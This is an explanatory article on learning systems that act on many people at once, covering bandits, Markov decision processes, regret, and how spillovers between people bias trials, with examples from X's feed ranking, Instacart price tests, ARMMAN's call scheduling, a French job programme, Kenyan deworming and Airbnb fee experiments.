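# Learning agents whose actions affect many people at once, from recommenders to public policy

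## The setting: one learning policy acting on many people

A learning agent is a computer program that chooses actions, observes what follows, and adjusts its later choices to score better on some measure. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such programs. Its standard examples pair one agent with one environment, such as a program playing a board game or a robot finding its way around a room. In many commercial and public uses, however, a single program makes the same kind of decision for thousands or millions of people, and uses the results from all of them to improve the rule it applies to each. Social media feeds work this way, as do some online prices and some health and welfare programmes. The theory comes from machine learning, statistics, economics and the design of medical trials.

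### Three cases

When someone opens the For You timeline on the social network X, software gathers candidate posts, scores them, filters out some and mixes the rest with advertisements. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced this process through X's published code and put the number of candidates at about 1,700. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the scoring step in the 2023 version of the code. A neural network predicts the probability that the user will like each post, repost it, reply to it and so on. The score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, with a weight of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The network's predictions are based on data, but X sets the weights by its own judgment, and it lowered the reply weight to 5.0 in the version it published in August 2026.

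An invented example shows how such a change can affect many users at once. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 1% of a reply, while post B has 20%, 4% and 0.2%. Under the old weights, A scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205 and B scores 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.027 = 0.167, so A ranks higher. If the reply weight drops from 13.5 to 5.0 and the other two stay the same, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.15. B then ranks higher for every user with predictions like these, starting the same day.

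The price setter is Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. From 2023 it offered retailers a service that randomly showed shoppers different prices for the same item to find out what they would pay. Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups found five prices for the same dozen eggs from one Safeway store in Washington, D.C., from $3.99 to $4.79, as the Associated Press reported in *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others for the same groceries, according to CTV News. Instacart ended the service in December 2025. The tests were only the experimental half of a learning system, because retailers still set their own prices.

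mMitra, a health programme run by the Indian non-profit ARMMAN, sends automated voice messages about pregnancy and infant care to expectant and new mothers. Roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone mothers to encourage them, but can call far fewer than are enrolled. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, a system that began drawing up the weekly list of whom to phone in April 2022. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports an earlier pilot with 23,003 mothers in three groups. In the group where the algorithm chose whom to call, staff phoned an average of 225 mothers a week.

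### Units, actions, rewards

A *unit* is one member of the population the system acts on, usually a person but sometimes a household, a property listing or a district. The *policy* is the rule by which the system uses the available information to choose an action for each unit. The *reward* is the number the designer wants the policy to make large.

| | Feed ranker | Price setter | Health programme |
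|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | a user | a shopper | a mother |
| What the policy uses | past activity, features of the post and its author | nothing about the shopper, in a random test | registration details, recent listening |
| Action | an ordering of posts | a price | a call or no call this week |
| Reward | weighted reactions | revenue | 1 for each week in which she listens |

Each entry in the reward row is something the operator can count, but none is the same as the person's own welfare. ARMMAN's count comes closest, since listening is meant to lead to better health. The price setter's reward conflicts with shoppers' welfare because, for a given number of sales, shoppers lose whatever the seller gains from a higher price.

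*Exploration* means taking an action whose result is uncertain in order to learn from it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that every autonomous learning agent has to explore to some extent, and that exploration is both useful and dangerous because the agent does not yet understand the consequences of its actions. An agent that explores too little gets stuck with a poor action that happened to look good early on, while one that explores too much wastes people's time, money or health on actions already known to be worse.

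### The bandit

The simplest model of this trade-off is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version, in which an algorithm chooses among K actions, or arms, in each of T rounds. It receives a random reward whose distribution depends only on the chosen arm, and it never sees the rewards the other arms would have given. When the algorithm acts on a population, each round is typically a new person. An arm that suits one person may be terrible for another, so if the algorithm can observe something about the person before it acts, such as location or device, it looks for the best policy for choosing an arm based on this context.

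*Regret* is the reward lost compared with always having taken the best action. Let μ(a) be the average reward of arm a, let m be the largest of these averages, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be the arms that the algorithm picks. Then

R(T) = T × m − (μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)).

Pricing fits the model directly. Each price is an arm, and its average reward is the price times the chance of a sale. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) credits this connection to work by Rothschild in 1974. Suppose a seller is choosing between $4 and $5 for an app that costs nothing to copy. Half of all visitors would buy at $4 and 30% at $5, but the seller does not know this. The average rewards are $2.00 and $1.50, so each visitor who sees the higher price adds 50 cents of regret.

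Suppose 1,000 visitors arrive. If the seller tries each price on five people and then keeps whichever earned more, the trial costs only $2.50 in regret. But with so few observations, the seller picks the wrong price more than a third of the time, which costs 50 cents on each of the remaining 990 visitors. Total expected regret is about $180. If the seller instead tries each price on 100 people, the trial costs $50, but the chance of a wrong choice falls to roughly 5% and total expected regret to about $70.

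Slivkins proves general versions of this. With well-chosen trial lengths, the try-then-commit method limits the growth of expected regret to roughly T to the power 2/3, where T is the number of people. Alternating between two arms until the data clearly show which is better lowers this to roughly the square root of T. Either way, regret grows more slowly than the number of people, so the average loss per person shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

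That result offers limited comfort because it describes an average, which no individual experiences. The gambler in the story bears the losses from exploration and also collects the later winnings. In a population, the losses fall on people who arrive while the algorithm is still learning, and later arrivals get most of the benefit. In medical trials, the original application of bandits, the reward is the patient's own health, so early patients bear the regret as worse health. In the app example, the seller bears it as lost revenue.

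### The Markov decision process

In a bandit problem, showing a price to one visitor changes nothing for the next. But phoning a mother may alter how she behaves for weeks. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, covers such cases. *Pilot Experimentation for Safe Exploration and Side-Effects Avoidance* (Åslund and Lomuscio, 2024) defines an MDP by a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward function. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) adds a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much a future reward counts relative to one today. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action.

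Verma and colleagues model each mother as an MDP of the smallest useful size. She is *engaging* in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and *not engaging* otherwise. The actions are to call or not to call, and the reward is 1 in an engaging week and 0 in any other. The real transition probabilities vary from mother to mother, and SAHELI estimated them from past data. Some invented ones will show how the model works:

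| This week | Chance of engaging next week, no call | Chance of engaging next week, call |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Not engaging | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A call to a mother who has stopped listening raises her chance of listening next week by 0.3. It also raises her chance of listening in later weeks, because listening tends to persist. A bandit model leaves out this later effect and values the call at 0.3 of a week. Without further calls, a mother who is listening now has a 0.8 chance of listening a week later, compared with 0.1 for a mother who is not. This difference of 0.7 shrinks to 0.49 the week after, and so on. If future weeks count at full value, listening now is worth 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … = 3.33 extra weeks of listening, so the call is worth 0.3 × 3.33, or one week. The same call to a mother who is already listening is worth a third of a week, so when there are only a few calls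 to give out, mothers who have stopped listening get priority.

A single model of everybody quickly becomes unwieldy. Twenty mothers with two possible states each have 2²⁰ joint states, or over a million. Verma and colleagues therefore give each mother her own MDP and link the MDPs only through the limit on weekly calls.

### Many learners, or one user

This setting has two close relatives. One is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents act in a shared environment and each agent's rewards depend on what the others do. *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) reviews this field. If the agents all learn independently, each faces an environment that keeps changing. Ding explains that a single agent usually looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, whereas several agents with different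 interests may have to settle for an equilibrium. The best known is the Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Two supermarkets whose pricing programs keep undercutting each other face these problems, but a single supermarket setting prices for a million shoppers does not, at least while the shoppers' habits stay the same and no rival responds.

The distinction between single-agent and multi-agent problems is less clear when agents cooperate. Cui and colleagues note that if all the agents share one goal and can see everything, a central decision-maker can run them with single-agent methods, though the number of joint states then grows exponentially. Whether a problem is multi-agent depends on how many separate policies are learning and for whose reward, so a large number of bodies, devices or accounts is not enough to make it multi-agent.

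At the other extreme, a system learns about one user, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where an agent works with a human and learns that person's goals. Åslund and Lomuscio contrast this with their work, in which an agent acts on many people and learns what is acceptable from existing regulatory institutions. With a single user, the person who puts up with the failed experiments also gets the improved service, and can often tell the system to stop. The system also has nobody else to compare that person with.

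Some systems are hard to place in these categories. A chatbot talks with one person at a time, but it belongs in the population setting if its developer retrains a shared model on ratings from all users, because each person's ratings then change the answers other people receive. If the developer instead freezes the model and lets it keep only private notes on each user, the chatbot is a one-user system.

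A fleet of smart thermostats can fall into any of the categories. If each device learns only from its own household, the fleet is a large number of one-user systems. If the manufacturer pools the data and sends every home the same updated rule, the fleet runs one policy, with the household as its unit. If the devices learn separately but respond to an electricity price that their combined demand raises, they are many learners affecting one another, even if nobody designed them to.

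The central bank is the hardest of these to classify, but it falls outside the setting because it has a single unit by the definition above. It sets one interest rate for the whole economy and cannot give half the population a different one. That rate affects everyone in the country, which is more people than most recommenders affect, and it helps savers and borrowers by very different amounts. A government that varies a benefit from district to district falls within the setting.

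### What changes with a population

As the central bank's difficulty suggests, the main advantage of the population setting is that a trial can be confined to some of the people. Amodei and colleagues mention robot helicopters that may fly into the ground while exploring. A lone helicopter has no spare on which to try a risky manoeuvre first, whereas a feed ranker has millions of users. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India, in which randomly chosen users received random posts instead of the ranked feed. Their exposure to toxic posts fell by 27% and their use of the platform by 35%. If a platform had switched everyone at once, it would have lost use across all its users, with no comparison group to show how much of the loss the change had caused. Medical trials can start far smaller. Åslund and Lomuscio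 cite the practice of treating three participants first and then waiting for adverse effects. Confining a trial limits how many people are at risk, but those people may not have agreed to take part. Instacart, for example, had stated on its own website that shoppers were not aware of its price tests.

People in a population can also affect one another, which is called interference. Li and Gao point out that X's ranking system shows posts to more people when they get reactions, so a change to one user's feed can alter what that user's followers see. A result from a small trial may therefore not hold once everyone gets the new policy. Interference is different from a shortage. When ARMMAN phones one mother, another may miss out on a call, but the second mother's chance of listening without a call need not change. That chance might change if the two are neighbours who talk about the messages.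 Åslund and Lomuscio exclude such links by assuming that the population divides into independent parts, which they call cells.

Finally, gains and losses fall on different people, and an average does not record which. Suppose a new policy reaches 1,000,000 users and the average gain is 1 unit, whether of money, time or well-being. The total gain is then 1,000,000 units. This is compatible with 10,000 users losing 50 units each:

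- the 10,000 users lose 10,000 × 50 = 500,000 units between them;
- the other 990,000 must therefore gain 1,000,000 + 500,000 = 1,500,000 units, or about 1.52 each;
- the average is (1,500,000 − 500,000) / 1,000,000 = 1 unit.

An agent that maximises the average would prefer this policy to one that gives every user 0.9 units and harms nobody, because 1 is more than 0.9. A small trial may miss the problem because only 1% of users are harmed, and a random sample of 100 people has about a 37% chance of including none of them. A large trial will include many of them, but each person receives either the old policy or the new one, so nobody observes any individual's loss directly. If the 10,000 harmed users share a recorded trait, such as language or region, analysts can compare averages within that group and find the harm. If they don't, and people's outcomes ordinarily vary by 50 units or more,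 the losses can be indistinguishable from normal variation.

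## Spillovers: when treating one person affects another

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment on one person using *potential outcomes*. Let Yᵢ(1) be person i's outcome with the treatment and Yᵢ(0) the outcome without it. The effect on person i is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes for each person, but if they assign the treatment at random to enough people, the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance before treatment, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect.

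The notation is valid only if i's outcome depends only on i's own treatment. This is the *no-interference assumption*, which the statistician David Cox discussed in 1958. Without it, i's outcome depends on the whole list of treatments z = (z₁, z₂, …, z_N), and i has a separate potential outcome for every possible list. For 100 people who each get a treatment or don't, there are 2¹⁰⁰ lists, or about 10³⁰, and a trial shows what happens under only one of them.

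### Two trials that give the wrong answer

Suppose 100 people are looking for work in a town with 50 vacancies, all of which will be filled with or without a coaching programme. In a trial, the programme coaches half of the job seekers. Of the 50 people coached, 30 find work, compared with 20 of the 50 not coached, so the estimated gain is 20 percentage points (60% against 40%). But coaching changes who gets the jobs without creating any, so if the programme coached everyone, 50 people would find work, the same number as with no programme.

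A vaccine trial can instead underestimate the benefit of treating everyone. Suppose 40% of a population catches a disease if nobody is vaccinated. If half are vaccinated, 10% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch it. If everyone is vaccinated, 2% catch it. A trial that vaccinates half the population measures a benefit of 10 percentage points, while the benefit of vaccinating everyone is 38. The unvaccinated half meets fewer infectious people because others are vaccinated, so its infection rate is lower than the rate would be without the vaccine.

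*Toward Causal Inference with Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) names separately the effects that these examples combine. The *direct effect* compares treated and untreated people at the same coverage (the share of people treated). The *indirect effect*, or spillover, compares untreated people at that coverage with untreated people where nobody is treated. The *total effect* on treated people is the sum of the two. The *overall effect* compares the average outcome of everybody, treated or not, at two levels of coverage.

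| | Coaching: share finding work | Vaccine: share infected |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | 50% | 40% |
| Half treated, treated people | 60% | 10% |
| Half treated, untreated people | 40% | 20% |
| Everybody treated | 50% | 2% |
| Direct effect at half coverage | +20 points | −10 points |
| Indirect effect at half coverage | −10 points | −20 points |
| Total effect at half coverage | +10 points | −30 points |
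| Overall effect, nobody to everybody | 0 | −38 points |

An operator deciding whether to adopt a policy for the whole population needs the last row, and an ordinary trial estimates the direct effect. A simple model shows when the two differ. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, write the expected outcome as

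Yᵢ = α + βzᵢ + γρᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if unit i gets the treatment and 0 otherwise, and ρᵢ is the share of i's neighbours or competitors who get it. In an ordinary trial both groups have about the same ρ, so the difference between them is β. Moving from nobody to everybody changes the outcome by β + γ. The coaching example fits this model exactly, with α = 50, β = 20 and γ = −20. When β and γ have opposite signs, as they do when people compete for something scarce, the trial exaggerates the benefit, unless γ is so large that it reverses the sign. When they have the same sign, the trial understates the effect.

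A smaller trial does not remove the error. If the programme coached only two of the 100 job seekers, those two would have a 69.6% chance of work in the model, and everyone else would have a 49.6% chance. The gap would still be 20 points, and the harm to each uncoached person would be too small to notice.

The vaccine example does not fit a straight line. Its figures at zero and half coverage give β = −10 and γ = −40, which imply an infection rate of −10% when everyone is vaccinated. When spillovers level off like this, we can infer little about one level of coverage from a trial at another.

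### Exposure mappings

An analyst who wants a middle ground between assuming no interference and allowing a separate outcome for each of 10³⁰ lists has to decide which features of other people's treatments matter. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, call this choice an *exposure mapping*. It is a function f that takes the full list of treatments z and some traits θᵢ of unit i, such as the names of i's friends, and returns i's exposure. The mapping is correct if any two lists that give i the same exposure also give i the same outcome.

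If f returns only zᵢ, the analyst is again assuming no interference. If f returns a different exposure for every list, no two results are comparable and the trial cannot estimate the average effect of any exposure. Aronow and Samii's main illustration uses four exposures for students in a school: treated with at least one treated friend, treated with no treated friends, untreated with at least one treated friend, and untreated with no treated friends. Comparing the last two gives the spillover on untreated students.

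Differences in how many friends students have also complicate that comparison. Suppose a school treats a random 10% of its students. The chance that none of a student's friends is treated is 81% for a student with two friends (0.9²) but about 12% for a student with 20 (0.9²⁰). Untreated students with treated friends therefore tend to be the popular ones, who may differ from the rest in many ways unrelated to the treatment. Aronow and Samii correct for this by weighting each student by 1 divided by the probability of the exposure that student received. An untreated student with 20 friends, none of them treated, counts about nine times, to represent similar students who were treated or had a treated friend.

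They tried the method on real friendship data from American schools, with the number of after-school activities as the outcome and made-up treatment effects, so they knew the right answer. The true spillover was about half an activity per student. A plain comparison of averages overstated it by 0.42, nearly doubling it, while the weighted estimates had no visible bias. The drawback is that rare exposures get very large weights. One student with 39 friends had a 0.00067 chance of being treated while none of those friends was, so the student would get a weight of about 1,500 if that happened.

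Randomisation cannot determine the mapping. Aronow and Samii analysed an anti-conflict programme hosted by 28 of 56 middle schools, in which only some students at each host school took part. They added a fifth exposure category for students at the other 28 schools, because merely attending a host school might change how a student behaves. Students at host schools who neither took part nor had a friend who did were 5.7 percentage points more likely to wear the programme's wristband than students at the other schools. The 95% interval ran from −6.5 to 17.9, so the data could not settle whether the fifth category was needed.

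If the mapping is wrong, the estimate still has a meaning, but a narrower one. Aronow and Samii prove that it estimates an average over the lists of treatments that the trial could have produced. In the coaching example, an analyst who ignores competition correctly learns that coached people do better than uncoached people when half get coaching, but would be wrong to apply the 20 points to a programme that coaches everyone.

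Exposure mappings remain the usual tool. *Design-based Estimation and Inference on Quantile Exposure Effect under General Interference* (2026) extends their use from averages to quantiles such as the median, which matters when an average hides losses for a minority. It keeps the common restriction that a unit's exposure depends only on treatments in its neighbourhood of the network.

### Spillovers that stay within a group

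Hudgens and Halloran made the problem manageable by assuming that people affect one another within groups but not between them. *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, a review of trial methods, defines *partial interference* this way. If 1,000 people live in 100 villages of 10, each person has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ potential outcomes under unrestricted interference, but only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, under partial interference. If only the number of treated neighbours matters and not which ones they are, the number falls to 20, because each person can be treated or untreated and can have from zero to nine treated neighbours.

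The matching experiment randomises twice, first drawing a coverage level for each group and then drawing the people within it who get the treatment. Untreated people in high-coverage groups and untreated people in groups with no treatment differ only by chance and spillovers, so comparing them measures the indirect effect. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras, randomised villages to a coverage level and then households within them to treatment. It assumed that the share of treated households in a village could affect everyone there but nobody in the next village.

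That assumption is easier to defend for remote villages than for job markets or websites, where the groups have no natural borders. The three best-known attempts to measure spillovers in the field each had to draw some kind of border between groups.

### Job seekers in France

In the late 2000s the French government paid private agencies to help young graduates who had been out of work for months. The programme was expensive, at €1,600 to €2,100 per person, because each caseworker had about 30 clients instead of the usual 120. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues tested whether it helped its clients at the expense of other job seekers (*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects*, 2012). They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a coverage level of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then randomly selected that share of the eligible people in each market for the programme. The trial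 included nearly 30,000 job seekers, according to *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials.

The results for men look like the coaching example. In an early presentation, Crépon and colleagues reported the share of initially unemployed people who later held a durable fixed-term job:

| | All | Men | Women |
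|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the programme, compared with unassigned people in the same areas | +2.8 points | +5.1 | +1.6 |
| Unassigned people in programme areas, compared with people in areas without it | −0.9 | −3.9 | +0.8 |
| Assigned people, compared with people in areas without the programme | +1.9 | +1.2 | +2.4 |

A trial that left out the areas without the programme would have appeared to show a gain of 5.1 percentage points for men, on a base of 17.2%. About three quarters of that difference was a loss to the men left out, and the remaining 1.2 points were within the margin of error. Displacement was larger where graduates competed mainly with one another. In the quarter of markets where this was most the case, assigned men did 8.9 points better than unassigned men nearby, but the unassigned men did 10.6 points worse than men in areas without the programme.

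The evidence for displacement comes from these subgroups. For men and women together, the loss was 0.9 points with a standard error of 1.1, so it could easily be chance. The researchers were surprised to find no sign of a loss among women. Their rough count in the presentation was two jobs gained for every one lost, but the working paper later that year concluded that the gains were temporary and the programme had very little net benefit. Whatever the exact ratio, the trial shows how far a local comparison can overstate a benefit, and it could show this only because some areas got no programme at all.

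### Deworming in Kenya

Intestinal worms spread through contaminated soil and water, so treating one child may protect others, as in the vaccine example. In *Worms* (2004), Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer studied a programme in western Kenya that gave deworming drugs to whole schools, some earlier than others. Randomising schools instead of pupils kept spillovers between classmates from distorting the comparison. Children from different schools live near one another, so they also looked for benefits at schools close to the treated ones. They reported less infection and better attendance among treated pupils, untreated pupils at the same schools, and pupils at nearby schools.

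The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation then paid for a reanalysis. *Reanalysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming program* (Aiken, Davey and colleagues, 2014) repeated the original analysis with the original data and corrected mistakes, including an error in the computer code for the spillovers between schools. According to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, the original estimate was that each additional 1,000 pupils at treatment schools within 3 km lowered the rate of moderate or heavy infection by 26 percentage points, and the correction reduced this to 21, with a standard error of 10. For treatment schools 3 to 6 km away, the estimate fell from 14 points to 5, with a standard error of 8, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

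Aiken and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of attendance spillovers between schools. Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2014), in *Estimating deworming school participation impacts and externalities in Kenya*, replied that this conclusion depended on giving heavy weight to the noisy estimate for 3 to 6 km. The infection figures can illustrate how such an estimate affects the result. The ring between 3 and 6 km has three times the area of the circle inside it, so suppose a typical school has 300 treatment-school pupils within 3 km and 900 in the ring. The nearer pupils then lower infection by 0.3 × 21 = 6.3 points, with a standard error of 3.0, which is just statistically significant. Adding the ring raises the estimate to 6.3 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.8 points, but if the two errors are independent, the standard error rises to 7.8 and the total is no longer significant.

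So adding another estimated benefit makes the evidence for any benefit look weaker. Hicks and colleagues have a point that this does not count against the effect within 3 km. But leaving out the outer ring means choosing, after seeing the data, an exposure mapping in which schools 4 km away do not matter. *Deworming externalities and schooling impacts in Kenya* (2015), written by the original authors, interprets the reanalysis as strong support for spillovers. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, was more cautious, saying that the new work qualified the original findings without overturning them. That seems right for short-range spillovers on infection. The total size of the spillovers is much less certain, because most of the pupils in the calculation are in the outer ring.

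### Fees on Airbnb

Airbnb provides a cleaner test because it ran the ordinary trial and the group trial side by side. The unit is a listing, and listings affect one another by competing for guests. In an earlier study of a marketing email on eBay, Blake and Coey found that ignoring interference exaggerated the email's effect about twofold, according to Holtz and Aral (2020).

Holtz and colleagues sorted listings into clusters of at most 1,000 that the same guests tended to view in one search session. In a random quarter of the clusters, they ran an ordinary trial, which gave each listing separately a 50% chance of a higher rather than a lower guest fee. In the rest, they used *cluster randomisation*, which gave all listings in a cluster the same fee. The experiment ran for six days in March 2019 and covered 2.6 million listings.

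The higher fee reduced bookings by 0.345 per listing in the ordinary trial and by 0.277 with cluster randomisation. The difference of 0.068 means that interference accounted for about 20% of the ordinary estimate, give or take 9 percentage points. The likely reason is that a guest who sees both fees side by side moves to a cheaper listing, and the trial counts both the booking lost at one listing and the booking gained at the other. If all fees rose together, the guest would have less reason to move. Hosts copying one another probably played little part, because only about a fifth of hosts had looked at another listing in their area during the previous month.

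The 20% is a minimum, since guests also compare listings from different clusters. Holtz and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, clustering never increases the bias if the treatment pushes all treated units in the same direction and all spillovers have the same sign. But randomly formed clusters barely reduce it, and the proof does not cover treatments that raise demand for some sellers and lower it for others. Pricing algorithms do this, so the guarantee excludes some of the learning systems for which it would be most useful.

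Clustering also makes the estimate less precise. Outcomes for listings in the same cluster tend to rise and fall together, so 300 of these listings carry less information than 300 separate ones. For clusters of m units, the variance of the estimate is larger by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. With m = 300, a correlation of 0.005 multiplies the variance by about 2.5. The Airbnb figures are consistent with this, since the clustered part had three times as many listings as the ordinary part but nearly the same standard error, 0.012 compared with 0.013.

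With larger clusters, fewer spillovers cross from one cluster to another, but there are fewer independent groups to compare. A company with millions of listings can still have enough groups, but a ministry with 20 districts may end up with an unbiased estimate that is too noisy to use.

### Switching everyone at once

When no sensible clusters exist, an experimenter can give everyone the same treatment and vary it over time. In a *switchback* experiment, a delivery company might use a new pricing rule in the whole city for some periods and the old rule for others, in random order. All customers and drivers are under the same rule at any moment, so no treated group competes with an untreated one.

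The weakness is carryover from one period to the next. Suppose a market settles at 100 sales an hour under the old rule and 120 under the new one, but closes half of the remaining gap in each hour after a switch. If the company alternates the rules every four hours and compares all the data, it finds a difference of 11 sales an hour instead of 20. If it discards the first two hours after every switch, a *burn-in period*, the difference is 16.5. With eight-hour periods and a four-hour burn-in, it is 19.4. But the company then discards half its data and switches half as often, so random events such as a storm or a football match affect the result more.

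*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) analyzes this trade-off for systems like this market, where the effects of the past fade at a steady rate. In a standard switchback, the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment, so halving the error requires an experiment eight times as long. Without carryover, the error would shrink in proportion to T^(−1/2), and an experiment four times as long would be enough. Well-chosen burn-in periods almost restore this faster rate.

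The periods between switches have to be long enough for earlier effects to fade, but the experimenter may not know how long those effects last. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) proposes running a series of switchbacks designed to reveal how many periods the carryover lasts. It also notes that precision depends on the number of assignments. A city that switches once a day for a month provides 30 assignments, even if a million people live there.

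With many separate units, varying the treatment over time can increase precision. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) simulated trials on 10,000 items and found far lower variance when the treatment varied over time as well as between items. The simplest estimate was biased when effects carried over into later periods. Randomising each item once, for the whole trial, avoided most of that bias but was too noisy to detect effects of the size simulated.

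Holtz and colleagues considered switchbacks a poor fit for Airbnb because guests often return to the site over days or weeks before they book, and could see the fee change between visits. Carryover would have been worse in the French programme, since someone who finds a job during a month with coaching still has it the next month, when coaching is off. Switchbacks can't be used for vaccines because a vaccination can't be undone.

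## Choosing actions and learning under spillovers

The experiments described so far assign treatments by a rule fixed in advance and are designed to give an accurate estimate at the end. A bandit algorithm changes its assignments as results come in, and every poor assignment adds regret. Spillovers make this harder because the best action for one unit can depend on what the other units get.

### Counting the joint assignments

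With A actions and N units, there are A^N joint assignments. For 20 people who each get a phone call or no call, that is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. An ordinary bandit algorithm could treat each joint assignment as a separate arm. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Network Interference* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the regret of this approach as roughly √(A^N × T), where T is the number of rounds and the algorithm assigns an action to every unit in each round. For the 20 people, this is 1,024 × √T, or 102,400 after 10,000 rounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average person cannot lose more than 10,000 in that time, so the bound is uninformative.

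If anyone's treatment can affect anyone else in any way, a learner that tries one joint assignment learns nothing about the others. With A possible treatments for each of N people, there are A^N joint assignments. If that is more than a million, 10,000 rounds cover less than 1% of them. Agarwal and colleagues point out that with such unrestricted spillovers, regret must grow with the square root of A^N, whatever the algorithm.

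Now suppose that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment and those of two others. Three treatments can combine in 2³ = 8 ways, so the algorithm has eight average rewards to learn for each person, or 160 for all 20 people. Each round yields 20 observations, one per person. If the algorithm assigns calls at random, it gets an observation for each average about once every eight rounds, and the rate would be the same with 20,000 people.

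### Sparse networks

Agarwal and colleagues build their method on this idea, assuming that each unit's reward depends on the actions of at most s units, normally including itself. Those actions may combine in any way. In an online shop, for instance, a product's revenue may depend on discounts on similar products but not on discounts in the rest of the catalogue.

They write each unit's reward as a *Fourier expansion*, a sum of terms for single treatments and for combinations of treatments. Take a person with one neighbour, and let x₁ be +1 if the person is treated and −1 if not, with x₂ the same for the neighbour. Suppose the person's average reward is 0.2 when neither is treated, 0.4 when only the neighbour is, and 0.6 when the person is, whatever the neighbour gets. The expansion is

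reward = 0.45 + 0.15x₁ + 0.05x₂ − 0.05x₁x₂.

When both are treated, this gives 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.6, as it should. The last term is needed because the neighbour's treatment helps only an untreated person. With s units and two actions per unit, the expansion has 2^s terms.

The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. For a set number of rounds, it gives every unit a random action and records every unit's reward.
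2. For each unit, it runs a regression of the rewards on the terms that involve that unit's neighbours.
3. It averages the estimated expansions over all units, which gives a predicted average reward for any joint assignment.
4. It uses the assignment with the highest prediction in all remaining rounds.

If the network is known, the expansion holds the same information as a table of eight averages per person. It becomes useful when the network is unknown, because every term that involves an outsider has a coefficient of exactly zero. The algorithm can start with all possible terms and use the *Lasso*, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, to find the few whose coefficients are not zero.

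Agarwal and colleagues measure regret per unit against the best joint assignment, which may treat some units and leave out others. They prove that, with a known network, regret is at most about (A^s × T)^(2/3) with high probability, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For the 20 people and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,860 instead of 102,400. With an unknown network, it is larger by a factor of about N^(1/3). They also give an algorithm for known networks that gradually discards poor assignments. Its regret grows with √T but also with √N, so they calculate that it does better only when T is at least N³, which is a billion rounds for 1,000 units.

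These bounds depend on recording each unit's reward separately. If an algorithm used only the population's average reward, its bound would be N^(2/3) times as large, or 100 times as large for 1,000 units.

Computation is a bigger obstacle than statistics. If the network is unknown, the regression starts from A^N terms. Even if it is known, a unit with ten relevant treatments has 1,024 coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 units, each affected by four units, and repeated each simulation five times. Their algorithms had much lower regret than a standard bandit algorithm. Jamshidi, Shahverdikondori and Kiyavash later tightened the theory in *Graph-Dependent Regret Bounds in Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference* (2026). Their bounds depend on the shape of the network, and they proved their algorithm nearly optimal for both sparse and dense networks.

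### The same action for everyone

Jia, Frazier and Kallus (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference*, avoid the A^N count by choosing an easier benchmark. They measure regret against the best single action, given to everyone in every round, which leaves only A alternatives to compare against. Their other assumptions are weak. Rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round, provided they are fixed in advance, and any two units may affect each other as long as the influence fades with distance.

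A switchback policy then works well on average. In each round, an ordinary bandit algorithm picks one action and assigns it to everyone, so it can treat the whole population as a single unit. Its expected regret is about √(A × T). Jia and colleagues also prove that no policy can improve on this rate in the worst case, however many units there are.

Measured regret can miss a real loss if the benchmark leaves out the best assignment. Suppose two rival products bring in $10 between them when neither or both are discounted, and $12 when only one is. If the benchmark must treat both products alike, an algorithm that always discounts both has no regret, yet it earns $2 a round less than the best joint assignment. Timing also matters when an action affects people who arrive later. *Foresighted Online Policy Optimization with Interference* (2025) distinguishes the losses that have appeared by round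 T from the losses caused by actions up to round T, some of which may appear later.

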